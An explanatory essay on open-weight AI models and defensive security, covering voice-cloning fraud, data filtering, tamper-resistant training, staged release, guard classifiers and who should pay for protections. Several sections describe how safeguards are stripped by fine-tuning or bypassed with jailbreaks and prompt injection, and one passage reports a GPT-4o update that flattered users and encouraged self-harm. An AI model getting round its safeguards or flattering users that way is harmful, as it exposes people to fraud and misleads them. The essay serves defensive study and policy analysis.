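# Open-weight AI models and defensive security: who builds the protections and how defenders get them

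## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download, run and modify. Suppose a fraudster downloads an open-weight speech model, gives it a few seconds of a company director talking in a webinar, and uses the cloned voice to phone the company's bank and ask for an urgent transfer. The model's developer does not know about the call and cannot interrupt it. Any protection would have to come from the bank, the phone company carrying the call, or whoever supplies their security tools.

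The technology for such a call already exists. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of speech models from the Chinese company Alibaba that clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The team released them under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits almost any use. Müller and Debus (2026) note in *The Watermark Shortcut* that listeners can no longer reliably tell good synthetic speech from a recording. Similar frauds have already happened. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* describes an entrepreneur who sent several million francs to an account in Asia after two weeks of calls in the voice of a trusted business partner. The Italian private bank Fideuram reportedly lost $108 million after a call that imitated a lawyer, according to ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do*. Criminals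 also sell voice cloning as a service, so neither fraud necessarily involved a downloaded model.

Some banks are more exposed than the one in the example because they accept a customer's voice as proof of identity. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in April 2025 that many banks do this and that deepfakes could defeat the check, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*. In *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, Barr (2025) said that forgers, who used to copy a signature, can now copy a person's entire identity. In Britain, the banks' trade body, UK Finance, also reports that criminals use cloned voices to get past identity checks. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* gives UK Finance's figure of £576.4 million for payments that victims were tricked into authorising in 2025, up 19% in a year. That total includes scams that didn't involve a cloned voice.

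### Weights, and degrees of openness

A model of this kind is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. The software turns incoming text or sound into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result back into text or sound. Training adjusts the weights over and over until the outputs come out right. This is the expensive part, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

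A trained model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, cites researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

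Users can reach a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as an app or a connection for other programs. Requests go to the developer's computers and answers come back, but the weights file stays on those computers. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the interface. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to the full release of weights, data and code. For security, the important step is giving others the file itself.

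"Open source" means more than this, although news reports often use it for any downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has published a separate definition for AI. According to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a release must include the weights, the code for preparing the data and training the model, and all the training data that the developer can legally share, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. A detailed description is enough for data that the developer cannot share, such as medical records. When volunteers tested the definition, EleutherAI's Pythia and AI2's OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Grok failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible licences, or both.

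When a developer publishes a model's weights without the training data and code, outsiders cannot repeat the training or find out where a bias came in. This is the Open Source Initiative's main complaint about such releases, and it is a fair one from an auditor's point of view. The missing material makes little difference to a fraudster, who only needs the model to produce a working voice.

### The controls a developer gives up

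The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has set out which safety measures depend on keeping the weights private. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* they include monitoring, classifiers (programs that sort requests into harmful and harmless), banning users, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, and withdrawing the model. For a voice-cloning model they would work roughly like this:

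| Control | While the model is closed | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can see which voices a customer uploads and what text the customer wants spoken | The developer sees nothing |
| Classifiers on requests | The service can refuse a script that asks a bank for money | The user runs the model without the classifier |
| Banning users | The developer can close the fraudster's account | There is no account to close |
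| Updates | One fix reaches every user at once | Users can ignore the new version and keep the old one |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies go on working |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who cannot monitor deployments also cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source. The point carries some weight because Z.AI, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, develops open-weight models itself.

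The best-documented control that developers lose by publishing weights is the ability to withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

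On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, a model that can produce 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. Eleven days later it announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", but outsiders had kept copies. The page of one unofficial package, *VibeVoice*, offers a backup of the code, mentions a backup of the weights, and says fine-tuning code will follow. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread. Bengio and colleagues think it a real obstacle for casual misusers, though that group does not include people planning bank fraud.

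Publishing a model's weights also makes labels on generated content optional. A closed service can mark every clip it generates, but a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave the mark out. Müller and Debus disabled the built-in marking when they generated test speech with six open models for their research.

Closed models are misused too, so the contrast can be overstated. Users get around their safeguards with cleverly worded requests (jailbreaks), and Tse and colleagues concede that customers have overridden safety training through closed developers' own fine-tuning interfaces. A closed voice service that never checks whose voice a customer is cloning gives the bank very little protection. But a closed developer can act soon after learning of the abuse, which the publisher of an open-weight model mostly cannot do.

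### What users gain

The UK AI Security Institute is equally clear about the benefits. Organisations can host an open-weight model privately without sending data to the provider, adapt it to a specific task, and pay only for computing. The provider cannot change or discontinue the model they are using, and researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights.

The bank in the example could use all of these. If it uses AI to look for signs of fraud in recorded calls, private hosting keeps its customers' conversations in-house. It can fine-tune the model on its own customers' accents, line quality and typical requests. It can also keep using in September the same version it tested in March, which matters to an institution that must answer for its systems. NTIA gives a comparable example from cyber defence, a threat-detection model called SecurityBERT that its makers fine-tuned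 from an open model, and notes that firms can run such systems on sensitive data without sharing that data with anyone.

The UK AI Security Institute has cost figures for models attempting a long simulated attack on a corporate network, which is a different job from defending one. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into the network as the others, so this is not a like-for-like saving. But on the tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

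Research access has already helped people who defend against voice fraud. Müller and Debus made test speech for a public collection of about 7,000 clips, which others can use to check whether a detector recognises fakes for the right reasons. To build it, they had to run the speech models themselves with the marking turned off.

These benefits and the lost controls have the same cause. A bank can keep its recordings in house, but a fraudster can also use the model without the developer seeing. No provider can take the model away from a hospital or from a criminal. A rule that restored the developer's control over criminal users would also take away some of the benefit to legitimate ones. How much defenders gain in practice is less certain than the list suggests because, as NTIA observes, many developers do their most effective cyber defence research internally.

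### Restraining the attacker's model, or equipping the target

A classifier is a program that sorts an input into categories, such as harmful or harmless, or real or AI-generated. A developer can run one on requests to its model, and a bank can run one on calls to its staff.

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output so that a matching detector can recognise it. In audio, the signal is a faint pattern in the sound wave. Chatterbox, an open speech model from Resemble AI, adds one to every clip by default.

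A watermark detector looks for one particular watermark and cannot recognise AI-generated content that lacks it. If it finds no watermark in the director's voice, the voice may be real, or it may be a clone from a model that doesn't add one.

A generated-content detector is a classifier that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. It doesn't need a watermark, so it can catch a clone that has none. But it will sometimes be wrong, and Bengio and colleagues describe the success of such tools so far as limited.

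Where a program runs, and for whom, matters more here than what kind of program it is. A model safeguard is a measure, trained into a model or placed around it, that is meant to stop the model from helping with harm. It acts on the attacker's model, so with an open-weight model it works only as long as the attacker leaves it in place. A defender tool is a classifier, detector, scanner or model given to the people who protect systems, regardless of which model the attacker uses. Because the defenders run it, the attacker may fool it but cannot uninstall it.

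Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) announced both model safeguards and defender tools. The safeguards, Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2, screen applications built on Meta's Llama models for harmful content and jailbreak attempts. They help an honest company control its chatbot, but a fraudster can leave them out. The defender tools, offered through the Llama Defenders Program, were a detector for generated audio and another for audio watermarks, which Meta was working to integrate into the systems of AT&T, Bell Canada and the customer-service firm Zendesk. The watermark detector fits this category less well because, although the defender runs it, it finds nothing unless the attacker's model has added the mark.

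For a maintainer of widely used software, the equivalent of the bank's voice detector is a model that finds flaws in code before an attacker does. Bengio and colleagues mention Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that reportedly foiled an attempt in 2025 to exploit an unknown flaw. Such a tool would be almost as useful to an attacker as to a maintainer. A voice detector is less dangerous if criminals obtain it, but a fraudster with a copy can test cloned voices on it until one passes.

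Interest in equipping the targets of AI misuse to defend themselves has grown as restraining models has come to look harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience, the hardening of society against AI failures and misuse, a fourth area of research beside risk assessment, development and control. It argues that research on resilience to misuse is essential for open-weight models because prevention is challenging. This explains why resilience tools are needed but does not show that they work. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures perform against AI, and they class the detection of AI-generated content as immature.

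The first decision for anyone who wants the bank to be better protected is who should build the protections. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies another downloadable voice-cloning model, urges those who put the model into products to consider watermarking and checks on the speaker's consent. It also encourages further work on detecting synthetic speech, without saying who should do it. Bengio and colleagues explain that such work tends to go undone because the benefits of resilience are spread across many organisations, so each has reason to spend too little on it. The developer, the bank, the phone company, a security vendor and the state could all plausibly be asked to pay.

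The other question is who should receive the protections once they exist. If only the largest banks have a good detector, a fraudster can call a smaller one. Barr was worried about smaller banks in 2025, and American Banker quotes his call for the firms that run many of their systems to invest in cyber defence and make it affordable for them. Putting the detector online for everyone would get it to these banks faster, but it would also give fraudsters a copy to practise against.

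## Working out which protections still work after release

If a developer could publish a model that stayed harmless no matter who used it, banks and software maintainers would need fewer tools of their own. Casper and colleagues sort attempts to build such a model into five groups, by stage in the model's life: choosing the training data, training the model to resist tampering (any change that removes a safeguard or adds a harmful ability), testing it under tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing copies afterwards. They leave out filters on requests and answers because users can switch them off.

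Only data selection and training change what a downloaded copy can do. Tests and staged release affect the decision to publish, and tracing helps people find out later where copies went.

According to Casper and colleagues, someone with enough data and further training can undo any safeguard inside a model, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult. They count thousands of text models that people have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A protection's value therefore depends on how much money, skill and data it takes to remove.

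### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Developers usually add safety training later, when the knowledge is already in the weights and hard to remove. Filtering the documents before pretraining is meant to keep the model from learning unwanted knowledge.

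*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this. The researchers compiled a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents passed. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones, using less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set, which must have included a good deal of harmless biology.

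They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard version of this test, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess and added a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but their general knowledge was intact.

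The more important test was whether someone could put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed, for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (pieces of words). Each step adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. The models substantially resisted relearning the material throughout, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

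Ten thousand steps is a smaller obstacle than it sounds because, as O'Brien and colleagues concede, anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more at very little cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard takes under $100 of rented computing. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, and getting that text may be the main obstacle. Developing the biology collection used in the experiment, along with related tests, cost over $200,000. A truly hazardous collection could be harder to assemble, though O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort of collecting such data and the damage it can do is poorly understood.

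Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein models, which biologists use to predict how proteins behave and which developers typically release openly. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. Filtering had more effect on larger models. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models' performance on viral proteins improved with size only 36% as much as that of unfiltered models, while their performance on other proteins improved 99% as much. However, most of the lost performance was on a single family of viruses, and performance on some other families hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost about $80 in the most expensive case.

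That figure is discouraging for a safeguard that developers already rely on. The makers of two open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left viral data out of their training sets. Recovery did take more resources as model size increased, so the safeguard might last longer in a much larger model. But attackers can get the missing sequences from a standard scientific database, so the difficulty of obtaining data, which gave O'Brien and colleagues some hope, is a smaller obstacle here.

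Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. They point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. That is only partly reassuring, because an expert finds and understands more than a novice does, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

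Filtering training data also does little to prevent harmful behavior. Developers who removed toxic text from the data did not reliably get models that resisted producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can catch, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. Even for facts, success depends on how the filtering is done. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers publish too little about their filters for a proper comparison.

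### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter

A developer can leave most virology out of a model's training data and still have a good coding assistant, but it can't leave out programming. To find a flaw in a piece of software, a model needs to understand how the software handles memory and what happens when an input is malformed, whether the user is a maintainer or an attacker. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, and no experiment has yet done for hacking what *Deep Ignorance* did for biology.

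Some evidence suggests that the overlap is close. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model unusually good at breaking into software, for that purpose. According to a blog post on the announcement, *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone. By contrast, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI trained its open-weight GLM-5.3 specifically for security work. A developer could decline to add that training, but judging by Mythos Preview, this would delay the ability more than prevent it.

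In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) experimented with removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They say filtering is hard to get right when the same information has good and bad uses, but they still consider it safer than protections added after training. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related technique that steers risky knowledge into a small part of the weights during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. One training run then produces both a restricted model for the public and a complete one for trusted users. For hacking, though, the developer would still have to specify which knowledge is risky.

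None of these protections can stop the fraudster with the cloned voice. The speech model is designed to imitate a voice from a short sample, so a filter that prevented this would make the model useless.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute observes that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. When it tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, it met little resistance from safeguards of any kind.

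Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's protections harder to remove. In one approach, the developer simulates the attack during training and adjusts the weights until further training on harmful examples has little effect. Another approach, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material while leaving the rest alone. Developers apply both after pretraining, so they act on knowledge the model already has.

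The results depend a good deal on who does the testing. Designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of models, the best defences last several hundred steps, and those that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) offers the explanation that current defences make a model safer as supplied but leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place, where an attacker can still get at it.

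Some of these protections fail without any attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their circuit-broken models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, and the protection quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. Tse and colleagues warn that commonly used, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training in the same way. A bank that adapts an open-weight model to its own customers' calls could weaken the protections by accident, so it should test the adapted model rather than rely on the developer's results for the original.

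Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped models from using a dangerous passage supplied in the prompt. Models with both protections resisted several attacks better than models with either alone, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. Teaching models false biology, on the theory that a misinformed model would be safer than an ignorant one, brought no clear benefit over filtering, and in many cases the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions went up.

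### What tests of published models have found

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can learn how well its safeguards will work afterwards by testing modified copies as well as the version to be released. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Tse and colleagues add that developers who plan to publish the weights should act on warning signs at a lower level of capability, because they will have fewer ways to contain a mistake.

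Results are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and its own measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. Shared tests like this would let buyers and regulators check a developer's claim of tamper resistance, which they now mostly have to take on trust.

In recent outside testing, the safety non-profit SaferAI gave Z.AI's GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses. The model refused none of them, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An attacker using GLM-5.2 for these tasks would therefore have had no safeguard to remove. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The same refusals might also block legitimate security work, such as an authorized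 test attack on a bank's systems.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had more mixed findings on GLM-5.2. It found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, which are working methods of using a software flaw, and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. But the model seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that this resistance matters little once people run the model themselves, because they can get around even robust safeguards.

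Z.AI announced more protection for GLM-5.3, which followed in August 2026. The journalists Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. Z.AI can run the screening and monitoring on its own service. Only the training changes the weights, so it is the only protection that necessarily reaches people who download the model.

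Anthropic then tested how well GLM-5.3's safeguards held. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The model was also highly capable. On a test involving flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, it produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded.

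Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed models and was considering a stock market listing when the study came out, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes. The capability findings have a second source. CAISI separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier, which Anthropic says broadly matches its own results. CAISI is an American agency assessing a Chinese model, so it isn't perfectly neutral, but it doesn't sell a rival product.

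The safeguard figures need careful comparison because they describe different versions of the model. The 64% figure is for the model as Z.AI published it, and a better-trained model might have done better. The 100% figure is for an altered copy. Claude avoids this kind of alteration because Anthropic keeps its weights private, which doesn't show how well its training would survive if outsiders could alter them. The altered copy of Z.AI's model refused only 2% or 3% of harmful requests on two of the three sets Anthropic tried, down from more than 90%, and kept broadly the same scientific ability. Other developers published modified versions within days of the model's launch.

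Running the full GLM-5.3 takes enough computing power to keep some attackers from using it. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the largest open-weight models to be dangerous mainly in the hands of well-resourced groups. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash weakens that argument. Kumari reports that, given public information about two known flaws, the model combined them into a working exploit with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.AI's prices. Anthropic ran its tests in isolated environments, so they measure what the models can do, not how often criminals have done it.

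Safeguards on closed models fail too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a safety research group, found hundreds of all-purpose jailbreaks that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Z.AI, xAI and Google can still patch their models for every user.

### Releasing in stages and tracing copies

A developer can keep control of a model for longer by first giving a few users access and watching what they do. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Until it publishes the weights, a developer still has the controls of a closed service and can strengthen the safeguards or cancel the release.

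Casper and colleagues describe several technical options between open and closed release. In a split deployment, users run part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its own computers. The constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down, and in small models attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part. A developer can also make a model run only on particular secure hardware, which many users won't have. Or it can encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has prepared, which is practical for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. Each method withholds something users need to run the model independently, so none is an open-weight release in the ordinary sense.

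Some developers also publish safety classifiers for others to install, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Shieldstral, a newer one from the French company Mistral, screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Both restrict a model only if whoever runs it chooses to use them.

After release, researchers can still try to establish where a model came from and what has happened to it. One method is a model watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model rather than its output, such as a generated voice clip. Developers can build this watermark into the weights, where it is harder to remove than a signal added by the surrounding software. Researchers have also used weights alone to reconstruct which models were derived from which, and devised statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently.

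These methods could help a hosting platform, such as Hugging Face, recognise a copy of a model it has already banned. Platforms currently struggle to find models that break their rules among the enormous number they host. Tracing is much less useful against a fraudster who keeps the copy private, because comparing weights requires access to them. It also doesn't repair flaws once they are found. Tse and colleagues note that because adopting a fix is voluntary, one weakness in a popular model can persist in many products at once.

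The table compares these protections with a defender tool on three tests. "Cooperation" means the attacker has to leave the protection in place or let someone inspect the copy.

| Protection | Does it survive modification of the model? | Does it need the attacker's cooperation? | Can its provider update it after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Longer than other safeguards in the model, but under $100 of computing can undo it if the attacker has the data | No, though it only raises the attacker's costs | Only in a new model |
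| Refusal training | Rarely | Yes | Only in a new version, which users can ignore |
| Tamper-resistant training | For several hundred steps in outside tests | No, until the resistance gives way | Only in a new version, which users can ignore |
| Classifier published with the model | No, the user can leave it out | Yes | Yes, for users who install the update |
| Watermark on generated content | Often not, and the user can leave it out | Yes | Only for users who adopt the new version |
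| Tampering tests | They restrain no copy, and a modified model needs new tests | No | Yes, testers can repeat them |
| Staged release | It ends when the weights are public | No, while it lasts | No |
| Tracing of copies | Sometimes, if the mark is in the weights | Yes, if the copy is private | The tracing tool, yes; marks in existing copies, no |
| Defender tool, such as a bank's voice detector | Yes, though a modified model may produce voices that fool it | No | Yes, on the defender's own systems |

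## Deciding who builds, maintains and pays for each protection

A voice detector on a bank's own systems keeps running no matter what a fraudster does to the speech model. But someone has to train it, retrain it as new speech models come out, and pay for the work. That could be the developer that released the model, the platforms that host it, the companies that build products on it, security vendors and nonprofits, governments, or the organisations under attack. They could also split the work. For example, a phone company could buy a detector from a vendor and rely on a nonprofit to test it.

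*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives governments and public institutions the job of deploying safeguards and investing in resilience. Many people would instead hold the developer responsible first, because a bank that has to defend against cloned voices never asked for the voice-cloning model to be published.

### The case for the developer

The argument for having the developer build the protections, or at least pay for them, is that the developer created the risk by publishing the weights, knows the model best, can act before release, and can provide protection more cheaply than anyone else.

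The claim about creating the risk is mainly about fairness, so it bears more on who pays than on who builds. Developers gain from publishing their models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, writes that the Llama models gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry even while rivals earned more by selling access. A company that gains this way has a weak case for leaving the whole cost to banks, although the fraudster, not the company, makes the scam call.

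Before release, the developer has an advantage because it knows what went into the model's training data and can generate thousands of test clips. Publication removes much of that advantage because anyone can then run the model, as Müller and Debus did with six models. The developer also knows little about the bank, such as how its customers sound on a bad line or which requests are normal on a Friday afternoon.

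The premise that the developer can act before release is the hardest to dispute. Only the developer can filter the training data, test modified copies of the model while there is still time to cancel the release, or give detector makers samples from a voice model before anyone else has it.

How far the argument applies depends on the developer. Suppose three graduate students publish a voice-cloning model. They have created a risk, they know their model, and they can easily delay its release for a month. But they can't support a detector for phone companies around the world for years, or compensate victims of voice-cloning fraud. A rule requiring such support and compensation would in practice stop them from publishing. People who would welcome that result should defend the rule as a restriction on release.

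All four premises may be true of a foreign developer and still not help the bank. According to The Next Web, Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer a reporter's questions about it. Licence terms don't help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence banned it. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Foreign developers sometimes cooperate, as Z.AI did when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, but a bank in another country can't rely on that.

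The original developer and the person who modifies a model share responsibility for the modified copy. The developer could foresee that people would alter the model, but the person who altered it knows what changed and can test it before publishing. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the damage when fine-tuning accidentally weakens a model's safety training. It seems reasonable to expect a company that republishes a model under its own name to run new tests, but someone who deliberately removes the refusals and publishes anonymously will not run them.

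The strongest objection to the argument is that attackers can switch models. If Alibaba supplied every bank with a perfect detector for speech from Qwen3-TTS, a fraudster could use another voice cloner. Each developer's effort therefore achieves little unless other developers do the same, and a developer who pays for protection gains no advantage over one who doesn't.

This objection is weaker where an attacker has few good alternatives. In Anthropic's harder test of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 sometimes succeeded, while two other leading open-weight models never did. Safeguards on the best hacking model could therefore matter for a while, even if attackers are free to switch models. This doesn't apply to voice cloning, where attackers have good alternatives.

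### The cheapest cost avoider

The premise about cost comes from the economics of liability. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned this into a practical test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) by asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them and to act on the answer.

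The cheapest avoider is the party that can achieve the lowest total cost of protection and remaining losses, even if another party's protection costs less. Suppose a bank expects to lose £1,000,000 a year to cloned voices. For £200,000 a year, its staff could call customers back on a known number before making urgent transfers. This would prevent £800,000 of the losses and reduce the total cost to £400,000, including £200,000 in remaining fraud. Alternatively, the speech model's developer could add a watermark for £20,000. If fraudsters mostly turned it off and it prevented only £50,000 of fraud, the total would be £970,000, so the bank is the cheaper avoider.

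The answer can be the opposite for another task. If the developer spends £20,000 on a set of test clips that saves 50 banks £10,000 each, the banks save £500,000 in total. These figures are invented. Real ones are scarce because there is so little evidence on how well resilience measures work, and this is the main practical difficulty with the principle.

In principle, the 50 banks could pay the developer for the clips, but they would have to find each other, agree on shares and negotiate with a dozen developers in several countries. When nobody is sure who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi advised charging the party that can most easily pay someone else to act. A large developer can hire a security vendor, which is a decent reason to ask large developers for money even when they are the wrong people to build the tool. This reasoning doesn't apply to the graduate students.

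The fraudster could avoid the loss at no cost by not making the call, but the police often can't find the fraudster. Among the parties who can be found, the victim is sometimes the one who can avoid the loss most cheaply. The principle would then make victims pay because they are good at protecting themselves, which many people consider unfair. A government can address this by having the bank make the calls and someone else contribute to the cost. Whether such an arrangement is efficient is a separate question from what the law now requires.

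### Hosts and companies that deploy the model

Once a model's weights are public, hosting platforms have some of the control that the developer gave up. Platforms that distribute the files can remove a model, put a warning on its page or require users to accept terms before downloading. The number of models limits how closely they can check each one. Hugging Face, the largest such platform, had more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues.

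Platforms that run a model for paying customers can do much more. They receive every request, so they can monitor, filter and ban users almost as a closed developer can, but their practices vary. Opper's *Muse Glimmer 30B* compares companies that run an open-weight model Meta released in August 2026. One has no abuse classifier. Another, EmpirioLabs, monitors for abuse by default but keeps no records, which must make it hard to notice a customer who spreads a fraud over several weeks.

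A host can have a legitimate reason to store nothing, since a bank may choose it precisely because it keeps no record of customers' conversations. But the host could still block obviously criminal requests as they arrive without storing them, and the original developer can't do this for it. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, tells the companies deploying it to run their own safety tests and add guardrails. That is fair for risks specific to one product but less so for abuse of NVIDIA's own service. However, Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a laptop, so an attacker can avoid hosts.

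A company that deploys a model knows its own users and rules better than the model's developer does. For example, the gaming platform Roblox (2025) fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models into a guard model that checks both what users ask and what the AI answers. It then published the weights and a test set.

### What the existing tools do, and for whom

Most of the tools that AI companies have published are guards of this kind, which an operator puts around its own application. For example, a hospital that uses an open-weight model to answer patients' messages could use Llama Guard 4 to check text and images for harmful content. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, this guard judges an image together with the text beside it and works best in English. Meta leaves testing in other languages to the operator, so a hospital with many Polish-speaking patients would need to test the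 guard in Polish.

Prompt Guard 2 checks text for attempts to take control of the model. A user may type a jailbreak, or an attacker may hide an instruction in a document that the model will read later, which is called prompt injection. The guard labels each passage benign or malicious. It processes 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises operators to split longer texts and to fine-tune the guard on their own data. LlamaFirewall coordinates several guards and, according to Meta, also checks for insecure code and risky plug-ins.

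With Mistral's Shieldstral, the operator writes a rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence. The classifier computes one number for "yes", *y*, and one for "no", *n*, and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*)

If *y* is 2 and *n* is 0, the score is about 0.88. The hospital chooses the score at which it blocks a message, and can change the rule without retraining the classifier. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) lists one graphics processor with 16 GB of memory as the hardware requirement. Mistral offers no hosted version, so the operator has to run the classifier.

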